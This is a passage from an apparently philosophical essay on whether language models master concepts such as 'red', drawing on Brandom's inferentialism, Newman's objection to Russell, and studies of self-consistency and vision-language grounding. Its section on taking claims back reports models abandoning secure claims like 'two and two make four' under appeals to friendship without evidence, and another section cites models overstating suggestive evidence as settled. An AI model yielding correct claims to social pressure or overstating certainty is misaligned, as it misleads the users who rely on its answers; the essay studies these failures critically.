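
Two further tests didn't need human experts. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged which it was. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and later graded its own answers. For instance, Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, which is right, and then disagreed with its own answer. Since either the answer or the grade must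 be wrong, every such disagreement reveals a mistake, though a model can also make mistakes that it goes on to approve. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a lower bound. On both tests 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing:

| Model | Disagrees about its own examples | Failure rate on its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
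| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The three reasoning models in the table rarely disagreed about their own examples, but they did no better than the other models on their own questions.

The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people, because Mancoridis and colleagues gave no human group the same tasks. They judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes shown as examples in the paper. This is plausible for rhyme, but less so for the sunk cost fallacy. Many people can define that fallacy but fail to spot it in a stranger's Reddit post, and some of the test material came from Reddit.

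### Do newer reasoning models do better?

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applies the same idea to puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the model to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a computer program, judge whether five pairs obeyed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

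The study tested five models on 400 well-known puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent in the ordinary way, and the other two solved fewer. But the five passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. They passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles written for the study.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Most of the models also ran with little time for reasoning. Even allowing for both points, the models were inconsistent, because they often wrote a rule correctly as a program and then contradicted it in another task. Their successes also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both.

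The puzzles involve grids rather than words, but similar failures turn up in scientific work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on ordinary calculations and then on "traps", versions of the same problems altered so that the usual method no longer applied. In one kind of failure, a model correctly defined a quantity as the average over a layer and then calculated with it as if it were the flow at the surface. Among problems that a model had solved in their ordinary form, the failure rate on traps ranged from 36 per cent for the weakest set-up to 3 per cent for the strongest. Turning on reasoning narrowed the gap between ordinary problems and traps for every model but did not close it.

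Reasoning can also lead a model to drop a correct objection. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. One definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted the requirement that the failure be in the primary component. In some cases the reasoning model wrote down the problem and still accepted the definition. The count excludes cases where reasoning helped, so it can't show how often that happened.

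Reasoning clearly helps models a great deal with some problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. This makes it hard to maintain that such models merely continue familiar phrases. But they can still contradict a rule they have just written down, which a person who could solve such a problem would not normally do. So we can't infer from a model's best reasoning how reliably it uses an ordinary word.

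### Drawing consequences and taking claims back

Someone who has mastered a word must also keep her claims consistent across a conversation. Suppose a model answers at different times that every scarf in the drawer is red, that Anna's scarf is in the drawer, and that Anna's scarf is green. Any two of these answers can be true together, but not all three. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to catch such contradictions. The model translates each answer into a logical formula, and a separate program keeps score for the model, in Brandom's sense, by checking whether all the formulas so far could be true at once. If they couldn't, the program identifies a set of conflicting answers, and a repair procedure revises them.

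A model can get a perfect score for consistency by never taking a position. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) therefore measures how far a model commits itself as well as whether it contradicts itself. A person who answers "It's hard to say" whenever somebody asks about a scarf's color will never contradict herself, but we would have no reason to think she knew what "red" meant.

What makes a model take a claim back also matters. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on five very secure claims, including that the Earth is round and that two and two make four. They appealed to friendship or raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but gave no evidence against the claims themselves. They compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer, but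 none of the five claims held up in every conversation.

The results show a gap in mastery, but they don't show how often a model would give way to an ordinary user, because the researchers were looking for conversations in which this happened. A good reasoner gives up a claim when she learns something incompatible with it that she has better reason to accept. For example, Ruth would not give up "Scarlet things are red" because a friend told her that friends ought to agree.

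Language models perform far better than the parrot, which draws no consequences, but less dependably than Ruth. That doesn't necessarily disqualify them, since people contradict themselves too, and Brandom leaves it to a community to decide how much of a word's inferential use a speaker must master. Mastery can also vary by concept. None of these tests concerned colour words, and inferring "red" from "scarlet" takes much less skill than constructing a game with a strictly dominant strategy. A model might therefore master the inferential use of "red" while its grasp of "strict dominance" was still unreliable.

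### Saying something and not believing it

"It is raining, but I don't believe it" could easily be true, since it often rains without a person's knowing or believing it, but there is something absurd about asserting it. G. E. Moore discussed such sentences, and the usual explanation is that anyone who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it. The absurdity therefore comes from what an assertion requires of the speaker, so the sentence is a useful test for the question of standing.

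Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", all from an imaginary speaker called Robin. The models generally rated these sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than flat contradictions, as people do. Their ratings also depended on whether Robin was asserting the first half. When she was reading it aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it.

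Zheng and colleagues then asked each model separately what Robin would be likely to say in each of 12 situations, and which of those situations she was likely to be in if she had said the strange sentence. The answers ought to match, because a listener can work out a speaker's situation by asking when somebody would say such a thing. Most of the models' answers didn't match. In one situation Robin has good evidence that something is true but still can't believe it, like a visitor who has read the safety inspection of a glass walkway and expects the glass to give way. Many models ruled out her saying the strange sentence in that situation, but then offered the same situation as an explanation of why she had said it. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned.

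Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Some models named Moore in most of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling a textbook example. To know how well the models match people, we would have to ask people the same pair of questions. The test also concerns the models' answers about what an assertion requires of Robin. A model could get these all right and still meet none of the requirements in its own assertions.

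### Who is answerable for what a chatbot says?

When Brandom's five-year-old says "The house is on fire," adults ask her how she knows and what they ought to do. They don't expect answers from a two-year-old who utters the same words. A chatbot connected to a smoke alarm could answer both questions better than the five-year-old. If being able to answer them were enough to make a claim, the chatbot would be making one when it said "The house is on fire."

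But adults also hold the child to what she said. If she made it up, they will be angry with her and slower to believe her next time, and she can learn to be more careful. Users do correct chatbots, and companies retrain them, but it is less clear that anyone holds the chatbot itself responsible. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes what can go wrong. If a model writes that the evidence is settled when it is only suggestive, a reader may use the claim as a premise for further conclusions, and whatever produced the sentence never has to answer for them.

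Inferentialism seems to fit language models in part. A model learns each word from its relations to other words, without being given a list that pairs words with things. People then rate its answers, which pushes it towards what a community accepts. But a rating only changes what the model is likely to produce next time, whereas asking a speaker for her reasons gives her the chance to defend her claim and perhaps to show that the critic was wrong.

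"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" (2026) argues that language models take no part in giving and asking for reasons. Its argument, which Sambrotta (2026) reports and extends in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, relies on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits one. If a child has so far said "red" only of scarlet things, her behaviour fits both the rule for "red" and a rule that limits the word to scarlet things. Her past behaviour can't settle which rule she ought to follow when she meets a crimson scarf. For Brandom, other people settle this by treating her next answer as right or wrong and holding her answerable for it. According to the article, a model learns only which words tend to follow which, so its outputs simulate assertions.

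This argument conflates two complaints, that a model works by statistics and that nobody treats it as answerable. On Brandom's account the first shouldn't matter much by itself, since he counts the five-year-old as making a claim without asking what happens in her brain. The second is a real obstacle, but it is partly a fact about how people treat machines, which could change.

Sambrotta reports that the article rejects the idea that a chatbot could speak for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a minister, because in an ordinary conversation there is usually no identifiable person for it to speak for. The article also rejects the suggestion that chatbots are like small children who have partly learned to assert. Sambrotta himself calls chatbots' outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but nobody to undertake the commitments. He notes that others are more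 open to the idea of conceptual understanding without feeling or awareness, and cites Simonelli's 2026 article "Sapience without sentience", which takes an inferentialist approach to language models.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the problem in terms of keeping score. A user can take a chatbot to be committed to what it has written, but the chatbot, on this view, does not hold the user to anything in return. This seems hasty if keeping score only means tracking who said what, because a chatbot can point out that a user has contradicted himself. The claim is more convincing if keeping score means holding the user responsible. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) examined whether a model takes responsibility for its own claims by giving Claude Sonnet a finding that conflicted with one of them. The model stayed coherent and could discuss changing its mind,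 but Muhammad writes that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This was a single conversation, so it is only an illustration.

### Does treating it as a speaker make it one?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that people can give a model's words meaning by treating them as claims. They imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement was still false, because her intention to talk about the animal determined what she said, even though nobody interpreted her that way. A model has no such intention, so when it produces the same sentence, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

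An inferentialist could reply that Sita's other commitments settle which bat she means. She would agree that the thing in the window has wings and might bite, and she would deny that anyone could play cricket with it. A chatbot will usually answer such questions too. But if it might have answered differently on another run, as GPT-5.4 passed different puzzles in its two runs, there was probably no fact about which bat it meant before somebody asked. The reply therefore works only for models with more stable commitments than those tested so far.

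Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes an intermediate position. When a model produces "The capital of France is Paris," people can infer that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital, and the model adjusts its answer if someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this is enough for the model to take part in linguistic practice, because it responds to norms. But he thinks it doesn't own those norms, because it doesn't treat its outputs as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. He points out that maps and written notes have content without having intentions.

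That comparison helps explain how a model's sentence can mean something. It is less helpful for Brandom's claim about conversion, which requires someone who has the concept, because a map of Paris doesn't have the concept of a city. Models do far more than maps, but Leighton and a strict follower of Brandom would probably disagree about whether responding to norms without owning them amounts to having a concept.

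### What difference would vision make?

Suppose engineers connect a vision encoder to a text-only model, and it begins to produce "The scarf is red" reliably when given a picture of a red scarf. Someone who thinks good inferential performance is enough for mastery should treat this case like Ruth's, at least for words the model already used consistently. If the model could define a word but kept misapplying it in text, learning to respond to pictures with that word would not give it the mastery it lacked.

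Leighton could say that the model now takes part in a further area of the practice, because people can correct its sentences by looking at the scarf, but that it still does not own what it produces. For Sambrotta, the encoder would add a reliable response to a simulation of claiming, which leaves the model closer to a very sophisticated parrot than to Ruth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue partly from text-only models' lack of information about the things words refer to, and vision would weaken that part of their case. But they also think that models lack the right intentions because of how they are trained and process information. Unless vision changed that too, "red" would, on their view, still be meaningless in the model's reports.

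On Brandom's view, the result depends on whether people come to treat the model as answerable for its reports. Vision would at least give them a new way to hold it answerable. John took the ties outside and learned to distrust his judgments of green under the shop's lights. A user who doubts a model's report can likewise photograph the scarf again in daylight, show the model the new picture, and ask whether it withdraws the report.

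## Do relations among words settle which things they should respond to?

A model can't call the right photographs "red" until something connects the word to them. Engineers usually make that connection by training the model on captioned pictures, much as Ruth could learn by hearing her friends name the colours of scarves. But a learner who already knew how "red" relates to other words might not need such lessons. Marianna, who saw patches of colour in a room with nothing familiar in it, could easily have mistaken the blue patch for red. If she had first read everything written about colour words, could she have worked out which patch was which?

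### Four patches on a wall

If Marianna knows only that "red", "green" and "blue" exclude one another, she can assign the three words to three patches in six ways, all of which respect that rule.

Now suppose there are four patches, and she knows that the colours form a circle: red is next to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue to red. She can also see which patches are neighbours, because each looks more like two of the others than like the third. Four words can go on four patches in 24 ways, but only eight match the order of the circle. She can put "red" on any of the four patches and "yellow" on either of its neighbours, which leaves only one place for each of the other two words. The eight assignments are the four rotations of the circle and their mirror images. People born blind, who also know that colours form a circle, would get no further with that fact alone.

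If Marianna also knows that yellow is the lightest of the four, she can put "yellow" on the patch that looks lightest and "blue" on the one opposite. "Red" and "green" go on either side of yellow, but she can't tell which goes where, so two assignments remain. One fact that separates red from green decides between the two assignments. For example, if she knows that fresh blood is red, she can prick her finger and compare the blood with the patches.

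The circle could not settle which word goes with which colour because it is symmetrical. No number of facts that stay true when "red" and "green" are swapped can distinguish the two. But colours as people see them are less regular than four points on a circle. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. With enough shades and precise distances between them, perhaps only one assignment of words to colours would fit.

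Marianna also had some help. She already knew that "light" goes with looking light and that "similar" goes with looking similar. She recognised blood as blood, presumably because her finger hurt. A system that knew only relations among words would have none of this help.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman showed how much this help matters when he criticized Bertrand Russell. In 1927 Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. For example, we may assume that the causes of the notes we hear form a series, as the notes do, but we can't know what those causes are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared such knowledge to "the kind of things a blind man could be told about a picture".

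Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the relation of the second. Suppose that among four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A has never met C and B has never met D. This group has the same structure as Marianna's circle of colours, although knowing someone is nothing like resembling a colour.

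Newman's objection is that any collection of things with the right number of members has any structure we like under some relation. Suppose we say that a kettle is "linked" to a dog, the dog to a scarf, the scarf to a door and the door to the kettle, and that no other pair is linked. Under this relation, the four things form a circle. So someone who claims only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure has told us nothing except how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is a problem for Russell because it would leave only the number of things for us to discover by investigating the world.

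With the circle, Marianna got from 24 assignments to eight because neighbouring words had to go on patches that *look* alike. If any relation between patches will do instead, the same trick makes all 24 fit perfectly. She can choose any assignment and call two patches "linked" whenever their words are neighbours. Adding more relations among the words doesn't help, because she can invent a relation among the patches to match each one. A text-only model could therefore have a complete and accurate map of how words relate to one another, and the map would fit any collection of the right size.

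Newman considered the reply that a list of pairs isn't a real relation. Suppose we want a relation that links one thing to each of three others but doesn't link those three to one another. If we name the first thing a and the others α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has exactly that structure. This relation is trivial, but it isn't just a list. A defender of Russell would then have to allow only important relations. Newman thought that if all we know about some relations is which things they connect, we can't tell which of them are important.

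His own solution was to admit that we know at least one relation directly from experience, and not only by its structure. He suggested the relation between events that happen near each other in space and time. But he warned that this gives up much of what made Russell's theory attractive. Once we admit one piece of direct knowledge, someone can fairly ask why we shouldn't admit more.

### What responses could add

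Marianna's knowledge of which patches look alike is direct in this sense. A reliable responsive disposition could replace that knowledge without any appeal to experience. Suppose a machine sorts patches by colour, and in poor light it mistakes orange for red more often than it mistakes blue for red. Its mistakes order the patches by similarity, and nobody chose that order to make a particular assignment of words correct. If we require similar words to go with patches that the machine tends to confuse, eight assignments again remain for the four colours.

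The machine's responses restrict the assignments, because it makes those mistakes whether or not anybody describes them. We could reinterpret the phrase "patches that the machine tends to confuse" like any other, but that would not change how the machine responds.

It is harder to say why we should use this relation in particular. Patches also resemble one another in size and position on the wall. And a learner's responses may not follow the pattern that other people's words reflect. The EyeMusic, which turns pictures into sound, uses a different instrument for each colour. If two neighbouring colours happen to get a trumpet and a violin, a user can't tell from the sounds that the colours are neighbours. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) also argues that a more general form of Newman's objection challenges every causal theory of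 perception, not only Russell's. So pointing to the causes of a response may not be enough without an account of which causes matter.

A response can also restrict the assignments more directly, by tying one word to one kind of thing. Training the machine to say "red" when a red patch appears rules out six of the eight assignments, leaving only the choice of which of red's neighbours is yellow. Since Brandom leaves open how a speaker acquires her dispositions, Marianna could first work out the right word for each patch by reasoning and, after some practice, say it without reasoning, as the physicist did with muons.

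### How much about the senses is in text?

This could work for a language model only if text contains enough of the relevant structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found early evidence that text contains some of it, since models trained on text alone recovered aspects of how colours are related in perception. They did not expect a perfect match, because many things besides perception affect how people use colour words.

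In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. Seven scales were not directly about the senses or the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, for example how much they experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or mouth.

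People don't agree perfectly about such things, so Xu, Peng and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as their standard. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model matched people less closely than people matched each other.

| Model | Training data | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
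| PaLM | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any scale about the senses or actions. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with vision, which suggests that its training on images helped. But the two models differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so we can't isolate the effect of the images by comparing them.

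A model that gives poor ratings may still have the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that people and 21 models, not all of them text-only, differed greatly in the properties they listed for abstract concepts. But it also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so a model may have learned more about the senses than it uses when it answers freely.

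Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (earlier titled *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*). This need not conflict with the table, because a model's concepts could be like people's in most respects and still fall short where the senses are concerned.

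None of these ratings would help Marianna much, because they measure how much people experience something by sight, not what it looks like. "Red" and "green" should both get very high scores for vision and very low ones for smell. A model could rate every word as people do without being able to identify which of the two is the colour of blood. We have to try sorting the patches to find out whether words contain enough structure to do it.

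### Matching without pairs

Researchers can now do this by measuring the distance between every two words and between every two pictures, then searching for the pairing of words with pictures that best preserves those distances. The method requires no direct comparison between a word and a picture.

For example, suppose people's use of colour words puts "orange" and "red" 2 units apart, "red" and "blue" 5 apart, and "orange" and "blue" 7 apart. Marianna looks at patches A, B and C, and judges A and B to be 5 apart, B and C 2 apart, and A and C 7 apart. If she calls B red, C orange and A blue, every distance matches. If she swaps "orange" and "blue", two of the distances are wrong by 3 units each, and the sum of the squared errors is 18. So she should prefer the first pairing. But if all the distances were equal, the error would be zero for all six pairings, and she would again have no way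 to choose among them.

Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tried this with 93 colours. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who had rated how different the two colours in a pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their hex codes, which web designers use to specify colours. Kawakita and colleagues also calculated the distances between colours with two standard formulas, RGB distance, which depends on the amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB distance, which is meant to approximate how different colours look to people.

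There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair two sets of 93 colours, and a random pairing gets 1.08 per cent of them right on average, which is one colour. The table compares each set of distances with the judgments of people with typical colour vision:

| Source of the distances | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
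| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's result is remarkable, but its training data included images as well as text, and Kawakita and colleagues say that its judgments may reflect both. The text-only model, GPT-3.5, matched 11 of 93 colours. That is well above chance, and its mistakes tended to land on similar colours, but at that rate Marianna would still mislabel most of her patches. The hex codes are a further complication, because a hex code specifies a colour numerically, and the models may have worked out something from the codes that they couldn't have worked out from the word "red".

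The test is demanding. The LAB formula's distances correlate with people's nearly as well as GPT-4's do, yet the formula matched only four colours. Calculating a correlation requires already knowing which colour goes with which, but here the search has to find the pairing, and a modest distortion in the distances can lead to the wrong one. So GPT-3.5 may encode more information about colours than its score suggests.

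The last row matters for Brandom's claim because colour-blind people also respond reliably to many differences in colour, but their judgments don't fit the pattern of typical judgments well enough for the search to succeed. Relations among words can guide a learner to the right responses only if the same things seem similar to her as to the people whose words she learned.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used pictures instead of judgments, in ten categories including cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the pictures and a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming the category. In both sets of averages, cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes, and the search for the right pairing between the sets relies on many such differences. A random pairing gets 10 per cent right on average. The best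 vision model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on one collection of pictures and 100 per cent on another.

DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions, so nobody had told the vision system which words to use. Some models in the study, such as CLIP, did learn from pictures together with their captions. The language side is less certain, because a text-only model can still be influenced by pictures if its training treated two captions of the same photograph as similar.

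People had also sorted the pictures into cats, dogs and so on before the matching began. Schnaus and colleagues removed this help in a further test. A program grouped the pictures into ten clusters by their embeddings alone, and the search then matched the clusters with the words. The best combination of models labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, against 10 per cent by chance. That is poor for a practical classifier, but the method used no labelled pictures. The result also partly answers Newman, because if no relation among the pictures were more suitable than any other, using the vision model's distances should not have helped.

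Larger sets are much harder. Schnaus and colleagues got good results with some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairing to choose categories that the two kinds of model arranged alike. This shows that such sets exist, but not that the method would work on 40 categories picked at random. They also name symmetry as an obstacle, since two pairings may preserve the distances equally well. The search can also stop at a pairing better than a random one but well short of the best. On one problem with ten categories, the best pairing was entirely correct, but three methods that usually fell well short of it got only 18.5 to 38 per cent right.

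### Are vision and language models converging?

Matching would be easier if models trained on pictures and models trained on text were coming to arrange things in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they are. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike, and it suggests that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

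Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures with the closest embeddings and the ten other captions closest to its own. They then count how many of the ten pictures have captions among those ten. If the two models' arrangements were unrelated, the expected share would be 10 ÷ 1,023, or about 1 per cent.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supported the hypothesis. It compared models trained only on pictures with models trained only on text, and concluded that they represent meaning in similar ways, including subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Two studies from 2026 are more critical.

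Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. On several measures, longer embeddings score as more alike even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high one. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, recalculated the scores, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement then largely disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart they are.

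Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, asked whether even the agreement about neighbours depends on the small number of pictures. DINOv2 and a text-only model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, but 0.8 per cent in a set of 15 million. This is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for the larger set. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept between 35 and 62 per cent when the sets grew in the same way.

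Koepke and colleagues explain the drop using a picture of a car. Among a thousand pictures, its nearest neighbour may be any other car, and the captions will give the same match. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so the models can reasonably choose different cars. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed steady as the set grew. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was probably also about broad categories.

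Better models and longer descriptions did not close the gap. Recent language models no longer follow the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, at least when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Lengthening captions to as many as 500 words improved the match with pictures, but nearly all of the improvement came within the first 100 to 250 words.

The relations that text and pictures share may be enough to tell the word for cats from the word for aeroplanes, but there is much less reason to think that they can separate "scarlet" from "crimson". Even if the relations in text and pictures matched perfectly, that alone would not answer Newman's objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the convergence claim, arguing that two similar sets of representations need a further criterion to fix what they are about. It recommends looking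 at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's internal states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It does this for language models and vision models, and finds that a single rotation approximately maps one set of directions onto the other. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal states of a model that can describe pictures, at the positions for one region of a picture. The model changed its description of that region but not of the rest of the picture.

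This is striking evidence that text-only models learn relations that could guide responses to pictures. But the researchers calculated the rotation from words they had already paired with pictures, so the result doesn't show that relations alone are enough to match the two. Marianna's eight assignments also differed only by rotation or reflection, and if somebody had told her which patches were red and yellow, she could have named the other two. A circle lies in two dimensions, but a language model's embeddings usually have thousands, and fixing a rotation completely in a thousand dimensions can take as many as 999 independent pairs.

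## What happens when vision is added to a model trained on text?

Researchers have used captioned photographs, which can supply millions of image-text pairs, to train a small map between a vision encoder and a text-only language model, leaving the parameters of both unchanged. This is the closest thing so far to an experimental version of Brandom's claim, because the language model keeps whatever mastery of "horse" it acquired from text, and the training adds a response to pictures of horses.

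### Two frozen models and a map

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, attached several encoders to GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion parameters. With an encoder called BEIT, a photograph goes through these steps:

1. BEIT divides the photograph into 196 patches and turns each patch into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. The map turns each of these into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the length that GPT-J uses for a token. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.
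3. GPT-J receives the 196 new embeddings in the place where it would normally receive words. The real words "A picture of" come after them.
4. GPT-J continues the text one token at a time, perhaps with "a horse in a field".

The researchers trained the map on about three million captioned photographs. If a caption contains "horse" and GPT-J gave that word a low probability, a calculation shows how to change each weight in the map to raise that probability. The calculation runs back through GPT-J but does not change it. The map for BEIT has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-J's parameter count.

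A linear map can turn, stretch and mix embeddings, but it is poorly suited to storing facts such as that horses eat grass. If the finished system describes a horse and then answers correctly that such animals eat grass, the second answer almost certainly comes from the text GPT-J was trained on. Merullo and colleagues also reasoned that such a simple map could work only if the two models' embeddings were already arranged in similar ways. The system still learns from captions which words go with which pictures, whereas Marianna matches words to patches without being given any pairs. Brandom's claim allows learning from captions, since Ruth can learn from friends who name the colours of scarves.

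*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) used much the same design and added a map from text to images.

### Teaching a word by example

Patel and Pavlick (2022) used no encoder. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the work, they built small grids out of text characters, where the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". For colours they used RGB codes, such as "255, 0, 0" for red. The prompt contained a few examples, and the model was tested on related words that were not among them. It might see examples of "left", for instance, and be tested on "right". According to Merullo and colleagues, very large models, about the size of GPT-3, could learn such systems of concepts from the prompt, with no change to their parameters.

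Marianna could do this once somebody had told her which patches were red and yellow. But a colour code is still text, so a model that goes from "255, 0, 0" to "red" is responding to numerals. Ruth could have done that from a paint catalogue before her training.

A year earlier, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues had used real photographs in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). Their system, Frozen, kept a seven-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained a whole vision encoder from scratch on captions. This is a looser test than the linear map, because the encoder could learn from the captions which differences between pictures matter to speakers.

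Frozen correctly answered 29.5 per cent of a set of questions about photographs, and 38.2 per cent when the prompt included four worked examples. Most of this success didn't depend on the photographs, since a "blind" version that received only black images scored 26.2 per cent without the examples and 33.3 per cent with them. Many questions about pictures, such as "What colour is the banana?", have a likely answer, so any test of this kind needs a blind comparison.

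When the researchers let training change the text-trained language model as well, the scores fell to 24.0 and 29.2 per cent. They think this is because there are far fewer captions than ordinary text.

In one example, the researchers showed Frozen a photograph of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it named the Wright brothers. It could not have learned this from the captions, because the makers of the collection had replaced proper names with general words such as "person". Frozen responded to the aeroplane in the photograph and drew a consequence it had learned from text. Brandom's account predicts this, since a speaker who learns to report aeroplanes can at once use everything she already knew about them.

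But the researchers hand-picked that example, and needed about five attempts to get outputs like it. On a large set of questions that require outside knowledge, Frozen answered only 12.6 per cent correctly after seeing four examples. A version with a much smaller language model, trained on the same text, got 6.6 per cent, which suggests that knowledge from text helped.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tested Frozen on made-up words, which had no inferential role. The prompt showed pictures labelled "dax" and "blicket", and Frozen had to say which of the two a new picture showed. It was right 53.4 per cent of the time after one picture of each kind and 58.9 per cent after five, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With five new words instead of two, it did no better than chance. When the researchers used the real names in the two-word test, Frozen reached 66 per cent with the same pictures,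 so part of the difficulty was in linking the response to a new word. But the real names also had an advantage, because the training captions could already have linked some of them to pictures.

### How much had the encoder already learned from words?

Frozen's encoder and CLIP, a widely used encoder, both learned from captions. CLIP has already learned from people's words to treat horses differently from donkeys before anyone connects it to a language model, so the combined system's success shows less about what the language model contributed.

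Merullo and colleagues therefore compared CLIP with encoders that had learned less from language. NF-ResNet-50 had been trained to sort pictures into named categories, while BEIT had been trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, with no captions or labels. A third encoder was untrained, with random parameters. They showed each system about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. In a separate test, each system answered questions about photographs after seeing four examples.

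| Encoder | What it learned from | Animals named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Pictures with category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
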